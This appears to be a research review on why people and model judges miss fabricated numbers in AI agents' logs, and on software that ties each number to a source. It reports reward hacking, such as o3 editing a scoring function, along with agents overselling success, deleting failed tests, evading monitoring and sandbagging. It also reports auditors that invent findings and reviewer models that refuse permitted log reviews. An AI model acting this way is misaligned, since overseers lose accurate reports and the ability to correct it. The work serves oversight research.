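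Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta's explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 16.7% of those with a consistent one. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have been easier. Even so, people accepted about 70% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation. The supplier entry would be harder to catch, because the invented order count and the wrong delivery rate are consistent with each other.

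Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, also tested irrelevant sources. They had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the software replaced the citations with ones found for other people's questions.

In one study, people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. The study reports that even irrelevant citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. Naboulsi found that asking a model for citations can make it invent more of them. A log template that requires a source for every claim could therefore lead to more false citations and more trust in them.

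In Ding and colleagues' study, participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. Hovering over a citation to see its web address counted as checking, even if the participant didn't read the page. Trust was lower for the answers people checked. The researchers did not assign people to check citations, so distrust may have led people to check, or checking may have lowered their trust. Average trust was 7.55 for answers where people had checked an irrelevant citation, statistically indistinguishable from the 7.73 for answers with no citation. The study measured trust and did not test whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

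### Trust and decisions measured together

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, asked 68 people about both trust and decisions. Each person read six answers to factual questions, with reasoning that was either sound or flawed. In the paper's example, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed version of its reasoning places Miami in California. Some of the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt.

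| Version | Trust in the information (out of 5) | Confidence in own decision (out of 7) | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 4.09 | 5.77 | 94% |
| Flawed reasoning | 3.81 | 5.47 | 86% |
| Statement of certainty | 4.14 | 5.96 | 96% |
| No statement | 3.97 | 5.59 | 91% |
| Statement of doubt | 3.75 | 5.31 | 84% |

Flawed reasoning reduced acceptance by 8 percentage points. Acceptance differed by 12 points between a sentence expressing certainty and one expressing doubt, although neither contained any evidence. People may therefore respond at least as much to an explanation's tone as to its errors. The purchasing agent's "confidence 94%" also expresses certainty without evidence, but as a number, and people who saw a single percentage in the experiment by Warren and colleagues changed their ratings only slightly.

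In the Miami example, people who accepted the answer made the right decision even if the reasoning was flawed. A manager may likewise be right to approve supplier B, which was cheaper, but wrong to believe that it had filled 1,240 orders. If the company tracks only whether managers approve good purchases, it will not notice the false belief. The belief could do harm later, for example if someone cites the delivery record to justify a much larger contract.

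Steyvers and colleagues collected probability estimates, which measure belief more directly, but only belief in the answer as a whole. To learn whether a manager believes the order count, a researcher would have to ask her how many orders supplier B has filled.

### What reviewers of agent records catch

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some participants had only the instruments, while others also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was usually right. When it failed to point out a problem, people who had it were more likely to miss the problem than people who had only the instruments. When it recommended the wrong action, people often followed the recommendation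 even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

A log reviewer might overlook a failed database query because the agent's rationale does not mention it. She might also accept a claim of "1,240 orders" even though the table open on her screen shows only 40.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people check numbers against a source. They showed 2,784 participants ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" (scopes are categories of emissions), and participants had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote the AI's suggestions themselves, basing the errors on ones that language models had made with the same kind of table. The last column of the accompanying table gives hypothetical equivalents from the supplier example.

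| Error in the suggested figure | Share caught | Equivalent in a supplier log |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | 75.7% instead of 77.5% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% | Supplier A's delivery rate given for supplier B |
| Figure that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% | A delivery rate that leaves out cancelled orders |

The second row is the most relevant to agents because Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most of the unsupported results in agent-written papers were real values in the wrong place. If a log had 40 such numbers, reviewers who caught 77% of them would miss about nine.

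Many log reviewers would do worse, because the participants had an easier task. They checked one number at a time, with the source table on the same screen and the rules printed below it. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, so an attentive participant would soon have learned to expect errors. A manager whose agent is nearly always right has less reason to keep checking.

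Automation bias does not explain all of the misses. Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so people may have missed some errors because the tables were hard to read. In one case, only 21% of people recognized that the suggestion was correct, and confirming this required knowing the difference between two ways of reporting emissions from electricity.

Reviewers with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier in a separate survey, which fewer than half of the participants took.

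People who review agents' work often do not check each claim against a source. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used programming agents. Many of them treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or skimmed its summaries and stated reasons to look for anything odd. One developer compared the agent's changes with its reasons and concluded that "it did the right thing based on what it said". This comparison can reveal changes that do not match the stated reasons, but not a false premise that affects both.

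Several developers relied on tests, which at least produce evidence by running the code, although the agent sometimes wrote the tests too. Others were far more careful, and one read and approved every line. The developers also said they trusted agents more when they knew less themselves. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company, and interviews cannot measure how many errors these habits let through.

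*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people reviewing an agent's record and counts some of the errors they missed. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and shows the user its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

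In the first study, participants asked the agent to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. One of them also wanted garlic puffs and fries. This participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

Another task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed the estimate, and none of those three got the right answer. Six cases are too few to estimate how often reviewers miss unsupported numbers, but they show that people can miss one in a live agent's record even when they have the screenshots and can use the browser.

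### Attempts to improve human review

In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but this made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. The bonus was small and most people could not win it, so a larger incentive might work better. Showing participants errors early did not help either. Those who saw three wrong suggestions at the start did about as well on the rest as those who saw three correct ones.

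Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and this extra work did change their behaviour. They rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, so their accuracy hardly changed (68%, compared with 66% for the others). A company creates the same incentive if its review form requires a written reason for an objection but only a click for an approval. It could even out the effort by asking for a short reason in both cases, although the experiment did not test this.

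The timing of an explanation seems to matter less. Sun and colleagues showed the model's reasoning immediately, after a short delay, or only when the participant asked for it, and found no significant differences. Each version had only 22 or 23 participants, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues changed the record people used to judge finished tasks, giving them one of three summaries. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

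The participants' reasons for accepting wrong answers suggest a problem with the flowchart. Several said the agent's process looked reasonable, and one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The purchasing agent's process also looks reasonable. The agent looked up the delivery record, compared the quotes and chose a supplier. But it misreported what it found in the first step, and a diagram of the steps would not show that error.

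For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the usual display and four with the new one. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the averages in the paper.

| | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
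| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when an error was caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when an error was missed (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people stopped rejecting two correct answers. They caught errors faster but did not catch more of them. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right.

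These results are uncertain because the study was small. Time fell by 0.65 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from a fall of 1.54 to a rise of 0.12. Confidence after a missed error rose by 0.85 standard deviations (0.01 to 1.88). Accuracy rose by 0.18 standard deviations (−0.52 to 0.94), so the true effect on accuracy could be a useful improvement or a decline.

The extra confidence may have come from the green check marks beside completed requirements. The researchers placed these marks based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a check mark. The marks only repeated the agent's claims in a more convincing form. Reviewers would get new evidence if a program awarded a mark after comparing a number with its source.

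Arguments for and against an answer could have the same weakness in an audit log. If the purchasing agent wrote the case against supplier B from its own summary, it might mention the risk of relying on one supplier and still repeat the 1,240 orders. A person or program with access to the order database would need to write the argument. Palod and colleagues tested the format only on exam problems, where a reader can sometimes find the flaw in the argument itself.

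None of the experiments described here gives reviewers an agent's log and randomly varies whether a number in it is real, fabricated or absent. Ding and colleagues similarly varied whether a chatbot's answers had relevant citations, irrelevant ones or none, but they measured only trust in the answers. Beck and colleagues measured whether people caught false numbers, but they never removed the number or asked anyone to approve an action. It is therefore unknown how much more likely a manager is to approve supplier B when the log entry says "1,240 orders" than when it gives the true count of 40 or no count.

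## How model judges and agents respond to numbers they are shown

Agents write far more than people can read, so other language models now do much of the reading. After the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents, the evaluation group METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI agents to do much of the analysis. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) quotes METR's warnings that these agents were often unreliable and that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

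Some models read a record to judge it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes several general tools for analysing agents' logs and a judge that searches the logs for forbidden web addresses. The US standards agency NIST (2025) encourages evaluators to adopt such tools and look for cheating. Other models read a record to act on it. If "93.4% on-time delivery across 1,240 orders" stays in the company's files, the next agent to negotiate with supplier B may rely on it.

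Research from January 2026 found that an agent's claims of progress can mislead a judge that does not check them against observed results.

### Real and false numbers in a market forecast

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) measured whether language models acted on real or false numbers they were given. Each model played an analyst whose client asked whether a price would be higher on a later date, such as whether Bitcoin's price would be higher in 30 days. The model could give a probability, search the web, or tell the client that nobody can predict the outcome. Aggarwal treats the last option as correct, because price movements over a few weeks are close to a coin flip and a web search cannot find information about future events. Aggarwal counted a model as having "committed" if it gave any probability.

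In the first experiment, 12 models received 40 such questions about share prices. They committed in 6.5% of cases when they saw only the question, in 14.8% when they also saw two past prices, and in 54.0% when they saw a full panel of trading indicators, which are calculated from past prices and trading volumes. When the panel belonged to a different company, commitment fell to 3.5%, so obviously irrelevant data did not make the models commit more often.

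In a separate experiment on false data, Aggarwal replaced numbers in the panel with the same asset's values from another date, keeping them consistent with each other so that the panel contained no sign of the change. Aggarwal tested 12 models, 11 of them from the first experiment, on 24 combinations of asset and date each. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Models | Short panel, real | Full panel, real | Full panel, six indicators false | Full panel, every number false |
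|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 24.5% | 37.6% | 38.3% | 36.8% |
| Three Claude models | 1.4% | 40.3% | 51.4% | 40.3% |
| The other nine | 32% | 37% | 34% | 36% |

The paper repeatedly describes the 24.5% baseline as "no panel", but its methods section and appendix show that models in that group saw the current price, its change over seven days, the trading volume relative to earlier weeks, and one momentum indicator. The experiment therefore compares a short panel with longer ones, and can't show how much false numbers would influence a model that had seen no numbers.

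Across all 12 models, the effects of the fully false panel and the real one differed by 0.8 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −4.5 to 2.7. This supports the conclusion that a false number can affect an agent's decision as much as a true one when the agent cannot check it. Aggarwal goes further and concludes that models respond to the authoritative look of the evidence and not to its information. The result does not establish this, because a model that carefully read and believed every indicator would also have treated the two panels alike.

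Models varied widely around this average. The three Claude models account for about three quarters of the rise from the short panel to the full real one. Claude Sonnet 5 committed in 4.2% of cases with the short panel, 62.5% with the full real one and 70.8% with six false indicators. Two OpenAI models and Gemma committed in at least 88% of cases whichever panel they were shown. Four models never committed, although one of these, Qwen3.7-plus, gave unreadable answers three quarters of the time. These rates also do not carry over well to other questions. Claude Opus 4.8 committed in 12.5% of cases with the full real panel here but in 86.1% of cases in another of Aggarwal's experiments, on cryptocurrencies, sports and weather.

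### Why the models committed

The models could read the panels. In the experiment on cryptocurrencies, sports and weather, Aggarwal also asked questions that the models could answer from the panel, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. The models declined none of these 859 questions and got one wrong.

The models could also recognize an unpredictable question when prompted to consider whether it was one. Aggarwal repeated the share-price experiment with an instruction to decide first whether anyone could know the answer. With the full panel, models called the outcome unpredictable 90% of the time, and overall commitment fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. Across questions with and without a panel, models committed in only 4 of the 910 cases they had called unpredictable. An equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent reduced commitment only to 47.6%. A company could similarly have an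 agent state whether the evidence is sufficient to answer a question before answering it. However, Aggarwal's instruction may have worked partly by hinting at the expected answer.

Commitment is also a broad measure. A model that gave its client a probability of 55% counted as committed, although that is close to a coin flip. With the full panel, the average stated probability was only 7.7 points away from 50%. If Aggarwal had counted only probabilities at least 15 points away, the commitment rate would have been 7.5%, not 54.0%. The forecasts were still slightly less accurate than always answering 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.250.

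The evidence comes from one researcher, who used 24 to 40 cases per condition and collected one answer per model for each case. Only the experiments on financial assets used false data. Commitment also rose with larger panels for sports and weather, but the weather panel included a real forecast, so a model that repeated the forecast's probability may have been right. When choosing a supplier, a delivery record does help to predict future deliveries, so an agent that relies on a real record of 1,240 orders is reasoning well. If the record were false, the agent's mistake would be failing to check it.

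Aggarwal also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to decline unpredictable questions, using 540 synthetic cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The model then did not commit to an answer on any of the 40 original share-price questions, with or without a panel. When the response format left no room for reasoning, it declined less reliably, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%, depending on the training run. One run, trained on slightly fewer cases, gave a forecast for all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrencies and weather, with probabilities that were on average 18.5 points away from 50%.

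The strict-format test used different questions from the share-price test, so the format may not explain the whole change. But Guo and colleagues also found that strict formats made agents conceal more failures, which is another reason to be wary of log templates that accept only a decision and a number.

### Labels and earlier scores

A model judge can also respond to a label attached to the work. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better response in 100 pairs of answers to questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They labeled each response with a sentence about who or what wrote it or when it was written, then swapped the two labels and asked again.

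| Judge and task | Labels compared | First response chosen when it had the first label | When it had the second label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | Written in 2025 / in 1950 | 72% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, answers | Human expert / unknown source | 62% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, answers | Human / unknown source | 54% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | Human / language model | 83% | 61% |

The judges never mentioned a label in their written reasons. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, so nobody could have detected the labels' influence by reading those reasons.

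Some of the claims are stronger than the data support. If the two sets of 100 judgments were independent, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so several of the smaller effects could be chance. The true margin is probably somewhat smaller because both sets used the same pairs. The abstract also reports that both judges, which are now old models, ranked experts above other humans, but the tables contain results for the expert label only from GPT-4o, and only on answers.

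Marioriyad and colleagues argue that a good judge should ignore such labels. That seems right when judging a short story, but an expert's name can be real evidence when the judge can't check a factual answer itself. In an audit log, a label's value depends on who attached it. A note that the finance department verified a figure is useful if the department's own software recorded it, but of little use if the purchasing agent wrote it. Tapwal and colleagues found that false labels hardly moved their judges towards the summaries those labels favoured, so the effect probably varies by model and task.

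Like labels, numbers can influence judges and agents. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) cites research in which judges moved their scores towards earlier scores they had seen, even when told to ignore them. It also cites a study in which agents adopted corrupted tool outputs more than a third of the time for every tool tested, and rarely warned the user. However, other research it cites found that judges often ignore a wrong reference answer. A company that wants an independent second opinion on supplier B should therefore hide the purchasing agent's "risk score 0.18" and "confidence 94%" from the judge until the judge has given its own assessment.

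### Judging with an incomplete record

A judge given an official record to check against may stop examining the other evidence. Shah and colleagues tested this with internet technical standards, whose publisher keeps an exact list of which document replaced which. Each test answer cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards and had to find the error. In some versions, it also saw a line from the publisher's list.

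With a correct line, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, which a simple lookup in the list would also do. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the list, so that it showed those outdated standards as still in force. The table shows how many errors each judge caught among the 24 affected answers.

| Judge | No list | Incomplete list | Same list, labelled "unverified" | Same list, with a warning that it is incomplete |
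|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete list than with no list. In most of the missed cases, the judge passed the answer without raising any problem. This also happened when the list stated only that no replacement was recorded, which was true.

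Warnings helped three of the judges but could also cause false alarms. Shah and colleagues had included 48 correct answers about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. With the incomplete list, which was accurate for these standards, GPT-5.5 raised no false alarms about these answers. After the warning it raised eight, the same number as with no list. The warning seems to have made the judge ignore the list, whereas a careful reviewer would have weighed it against the texts.

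Some judges may detect a conflict but have no way to report it. When the researchers added an option to report that a record disagrees with the other evidence, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 affected answers, while the other judges chose it for at most three. Such an option is easy to add to a review form.

The experiment covers one kind of citation error in one collection of documents, and a second random choice of deletions gave similar results. Nobody has run the same test with numbers. If the effect also occurs with numbers, a company that gives its judge an incomplete list of failed database queries could make the judge less accurate. The judge might find no failed query behind "1,240 orders" and pass the number, even if its input includes the 40 orders.

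### False alarms in automated log review

A judge that reads thousands of logs will also flag many that contain no problem. METR (2025) published a collection of agent transcripts that people had labelled for misbehaviour, including reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a better score) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). In one transcript, the model o3 edited a scoring function so that every answer would pass. The best AI monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour when METR allowed them to wrongly flag 5% of the transcripts that contained none.

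Hall and Thompson repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to review the logs. OpenTools' news report *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* appears to describe this study. It gives a detection rate of about 98% for reward hacking and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

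That ratio depends heavily on how common misbehaviour is. If a share $p$ of the logs contain a problem, and the auditor flags a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of the innocent ones, then

$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{real catches}} = \frac{f(1-p)}{sp}$$

If $s$ is 98% and the false-alarm rate $f$ is 5%, the ratio of 3,000 to 2,000 implies that about 3.3% of logs have problems. The ratio would be the same if 2% of logs had problems and $f$ were 3%. The next table applies the 98% and 5% rates to 10,000 logs.

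| Logs with a problem | Real catches | False alarms | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 980 | 450 | 31% |
| 2% | 196 | 490 | 71% |
| 0.2% | about 20 | 499 | 96% |

The middle row is fairly realistic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found that about 2% contained a severe case of overselling success. In one, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it failed to convert. About 2% of all sessions contained a severe attempt to evade monitoring.

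At that rate, reviewers would have 686 flagged logs to read. Participants in the Grunde-McLaughlin study took about four and a half minutes to catch an error with the usual display. At that pace, the flagged logs would take about 52 hours and all 10,000 would take about 750, so the auditor still saves more than 90% of the reading time. The greater risk may be that reviewers who find nothing wrong in seven flags out of ten start to dismiss the rest too quickly. The auditor would need a false-alarm rate of 2% to produce only one false alarm per real catch, and the stricter threshold would make it miss more real cases.

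Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't good enough where a company must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common a problem is. To make that estimate, a company can correct the total number of flags for the auditor's known error rates without deciding which flags are right.

Detection rates may be lower than these on real logs. METR notes that its collection has few natural examples of misbehaviour and little variety, and most of the sandbagging came from models that researchers had told to sabotage the task. Detecting a false number also differs from detecting an edited scoring function. In the test by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 raised false alarms about as rarely as the auditors here but missed more than a third of the unsupported claims.

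A detector does better when it can search for the number in the output of code that ran. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tests a detector for agents that give the right value without having done the work. It flagged 36 of 38 correct values that researchers had inserted and no code had produced, but only 2 of 45 values that code had produced. Detecting a value that no code produced is easier than spotting a real value in the wrong place, which the test by Alfaqeeh and colleagues mostly required.

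Asking the same judge several times adds little accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that repeated votes from one judge tend to share the same errors, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 on one test. If a judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of five votes would be right 94% of the time with independent errors, but only 81% at a correlation of 0.7, according to the formula that best fitted the paper's results. Combining different models also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent.

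Training an auditor to find more problems can make it invent them. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes training models to question other models and uncover hidden behaviour. When the researchers rewarded an auditor for how concerning its results looked, or for finding a behaviour they had planted, it learned to invent alarming findings or report conclusions it had not established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model. They also had to include models with nothing to find to keep false alarms low.

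## Tying each number to a source or a calculation

People and model judges both miss many false numbers, so some developers have ordinary software check each number before anyone reads it. The software can compare the number with a stored value, insert the stored value itself, or keep the calculation that produced it. Any of these could stop a log from recording 1,240 orders when the query returned 40.

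### Proof-Carrying Numbers

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a system that compares numbers with stored values. The World Bank, where Solatorio works, has built the system into a chatbot for development statistics. Each number goes through four steps.

1. A program retrieves the data and returns each value as a "claim" with its own identifier. The claim also names the quantity, the country, the date and the unit.
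2. The model writes its answer and puts each number inside a tag that contains the claim's identifier.
3. A separate program looks up the identifier and compares the model's number with the value in the claim.
4. The interface displays the number with a check mark if the two match and with a warning if they don't. If the model gave no identifier, the number appears without either mark.

Solatorio calls these three results verified, flagged and bare. The model can't mark a number as verified by writing a check mark, because the interface ignores any marks in the model's text and uses only the comparison. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* contrasts this with citations, since a model can cite a legitimate source and still misstate the number in it.

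The company or the data provider decides which matching rules to allow, and a number has to pass only one of them.

| Rule | Condition | Example that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The number equals the source value | 5.7 for 5.7 |
| Rounded | Both round to the same value at a set precision | 6 for 5.7, at whole-number precision |
| Alias | The number times an allowed scale equals the source value | "5.7 thousand" for 5,700 |
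| Tolerance | The number is within a set distance, and the text includes a word such as "about" | "about 5.5" for 5.7, with a distance of 0.3 |

In the paper's rounding example, the official figure for economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 is 5.7%. If the policy allows rounding to whole numbers, a model that writes 6% gets a check mark. Yet the paper's introduction uses the same two figures as an example of the errors the system should prevent. Both views are reasonable for different purposes, so a check mark means little unless the reader knows which rule the number passed.

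### A flaw in the rounding rule

As written, the rounding rule rounds both numbers to $d$ decimal places before comparing them:

$$\text{round}_d(\text{displayed}) = \text{round}_d(\text{source})$$

At whole-number precision, 6.4 and 5.7 both round to 6, so a model could report growth of 6.4% and get a check mark. Nobody would arrive at 6.4 by rounding 5.7. The simplest repair is to round only the source:

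$$\text{displayed} = \text{round}_d(\text{source})$$

Now only 6 passes. The program also has to consider how the model wrote the number, because 6 and 6.0 are equal but 6.0 implies a more exact figure. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use a rule that handles this. If the displayed number has $k$ decimal places, it must satisfy

$$|\text{source} - \text{displayed}| \le \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-k}$$

A reported number passes if it differs from the sourced or calculated value by no more than half a unit in its last digit, plus a tiny allowance for computer arithmetic. If the value is 5.7, then 6 passes because it has no decimal places and the difference of 0.3 is within its limit of 0.5. Both 6.0 and 6.4 fail because they have one decimal place, so their limit is 0.05. A company that considers 6% too rough can also set a minimum number of decimal places.

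The exact rule, by contrast, can flag correct numbers. In Solatorio's demonstration, the database returned 5.69201612823412, the model wrote 5.69%, and the interface displayed a warning. In the World Bank's *Data AI Chatbot* documentation, "unverified" means that the model answered without a tool result to support the number. That explanation would be wrong here, because the model had correctly rounded a tool result.

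Tolerances can be far too loose for small numbers. Solatorio's rule allows a fixed distance or a percentage of the source value, whichever is larger. *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (2026) uses the same kind of rule, with limits of 0.5 or 2%, to check numbers in descriptions of charts. Those limits would let a quote of 88 be off by 1.76, which is sensible. But supplier B's share of late orders is 0.225, so "about 0.18" and "about 0.7" would both pass.

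The alias rule needs tightening too. Read literally, it does not require the word "thousand" to appear, so "5" could pass for 5,000.

### What a check mark does not cover

Solatorio proves that a number gets a check mark only if it satisfies an allowed rule for some claim. The proof is valid, but it follows directly from how the program works and would hold for any rule, including the one that accepts 6.4. If a model made up 6.4 and attached the right identifier, the number would get a check mark, which contradicts the paper's further conclusion that no fabricated value can get one.

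Even with better rules, a correct number can end up in a false sentence. Suppose the 93.4% in the purchasing agent's log is really supplier A's on-time rate, which the database returned as a claim. If the agent writes that supplier B delivered 93.4% of orders on time and attaches supplier A's identifier, the number still gets a check mark, because the program compares only the values and ignores the supplier named in the claim. A reader would have to open the details behind the mark to notice the mistake, and few people open sources.

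In a milder case from Solatorio's demonstration, the model wrote that growth in 2024 "is projected to be 5.69%", although the tool's output did not describe the figure as a projection. Changing the policy to allow rounding would give the number a check mark, but the word "projected" would still be unchecked.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that tries to catch numbers that appear in an agent's files but mean something else there. It compares the words around a number with the labels of matching values in the files. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749, and the program certified it because the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files. The best match was a configuration setting, so the program did not certify the number. To guard against coincidences, the program also repeats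 the comparison with up to ten slightly altered numbers and certifies the original only if it scores higher than all of them.

The program certified 85 of the 211 hand-labelled numbers that Claude Opus 5.5 also judged. Seven of those 85 lacked proper support, while Claude accepted 19 unsupported numbers. However, 80 of the 126 numbers the program did not certify were also supported. Among the 129 numbers not used for tuning, the program and Claude both accepted 52, of which 51 were supported.

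Across 99 papers, the program certified 76% of the numbers from one OpenAI agent and 63% from another, but only 8% to 17% from each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable each agent's numbers are, but the program must also be much better at finding the first agent's sources, because it certified 76% of that agent's numbers while finding only about a third of supported numbers overall.

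A number with a check mark can also be wrong because its source is wrong. If the query program had cut the list of orders short, "40 orders" would still get a check mark. Solatorio acknowledges that the system guarantees only that a number matches the chosen source, not that the data are correct.

Finally, the system can check only the numbers that the model tags. An untagged "1,240 orders" stays in the text unmarked, and a hurried reader may not notice. The best available figures on how often models follow such instructions come from *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), which describes a related system that prompts models to append structured information about the basis for their claims. Claude did so in about 92% of responses, GPT-4 in 88% and open-weight models in 85%. These rates cover whole responses, so a response could count as compliant even if it omitted the basis for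 one of its numbers.

Proof-Carrying Numbers has proofs, released software and a working chatbot, but no published field test. Solatorio mentions that models tagged numbers with "reasonable recall" in early experiments, but gives no figures. The paper does not measure how often models attach the wrong identifier or how readers respond to the marks, although it warns that readers may think the marks mean the whole answer is correct. The World Bank promotes the system for financial reporting and for regulated or audit-sensitive settings, where these missing measurements would matter most.

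### Pointers in place of numbers

A second design keeps the model from writing the digits. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a pointer to a field in the data, and software inserts the value. The purchasing agent would write "Supplier B filled `{{supplier_b.orders}}` orders", and the log would read "Supplier B filled 40 orders", so the model can't miscopy the number. If the model points to a field that doesn't exist, the software inserts "undefined", which a reader will easily notice.

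The model can still point to the wrong field, but this was rare in a test on summaries of basketball games. Three of the researchers checked the pointers in 20 summaries from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and judged more than 99.5% of them correct. Searching the data afterwards for each value in the text found the right field only 35% to 46% of the time, because many statistics in a game have the same value.

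The pointer format made some answers worse. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers in ordinary text and 21 with pointers. For GPT-4, the numbers were 30 and 28. Both models are old, and the drop would probably be smaller with newer ones.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also tested whether pointers help readers. They asked 60 people to compare game summaries with the underlying statistics and decide whether each summary contained an error. For half the summaries, readers could hover over a number to see which field it came from. The researchers created the errors by replacing one pointer with another whose value was within two units of the original, so each wrong number was a real statistic in the wrong place.

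People found the errors equally often with and without the pointers. With pointers, they took 20% less time, felt 5% more confident and found the task 14% easier. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly found that a display with links to evidence helped people catch errors faster but didn't help them catch more.

The model can still put the wrong words around a correct pointer, as in "Supplier B lost 40 orders", or type a number such as "1,240" directly. A company's software could reject any digits outside a pointer, but a reviewer would still need to check the wording.

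### Calculations stored as code

Many numbers in a rationale are calculated, so no single field contains them. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues let the model put arithmetic inside a pointer, such as the difference between two quotes. On 200 school-level problems with very large numbers, GPT-4 got 64% right when it wrote out its reasoning in words, 75% when it put arithmetic in pointers, and 79.5% when it wrote a program.

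*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stores the whole chain from data to conclusion. The agent analyses data by writing code, and the software automatically records which variables each result came from. The agent then attaches a sentence, such as "Supplier B delivered 77.5% of its orders on time", to a result. It can also combine several sentences into a conclusion and record its reason. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion can follow the chain back to the step that went wrong.

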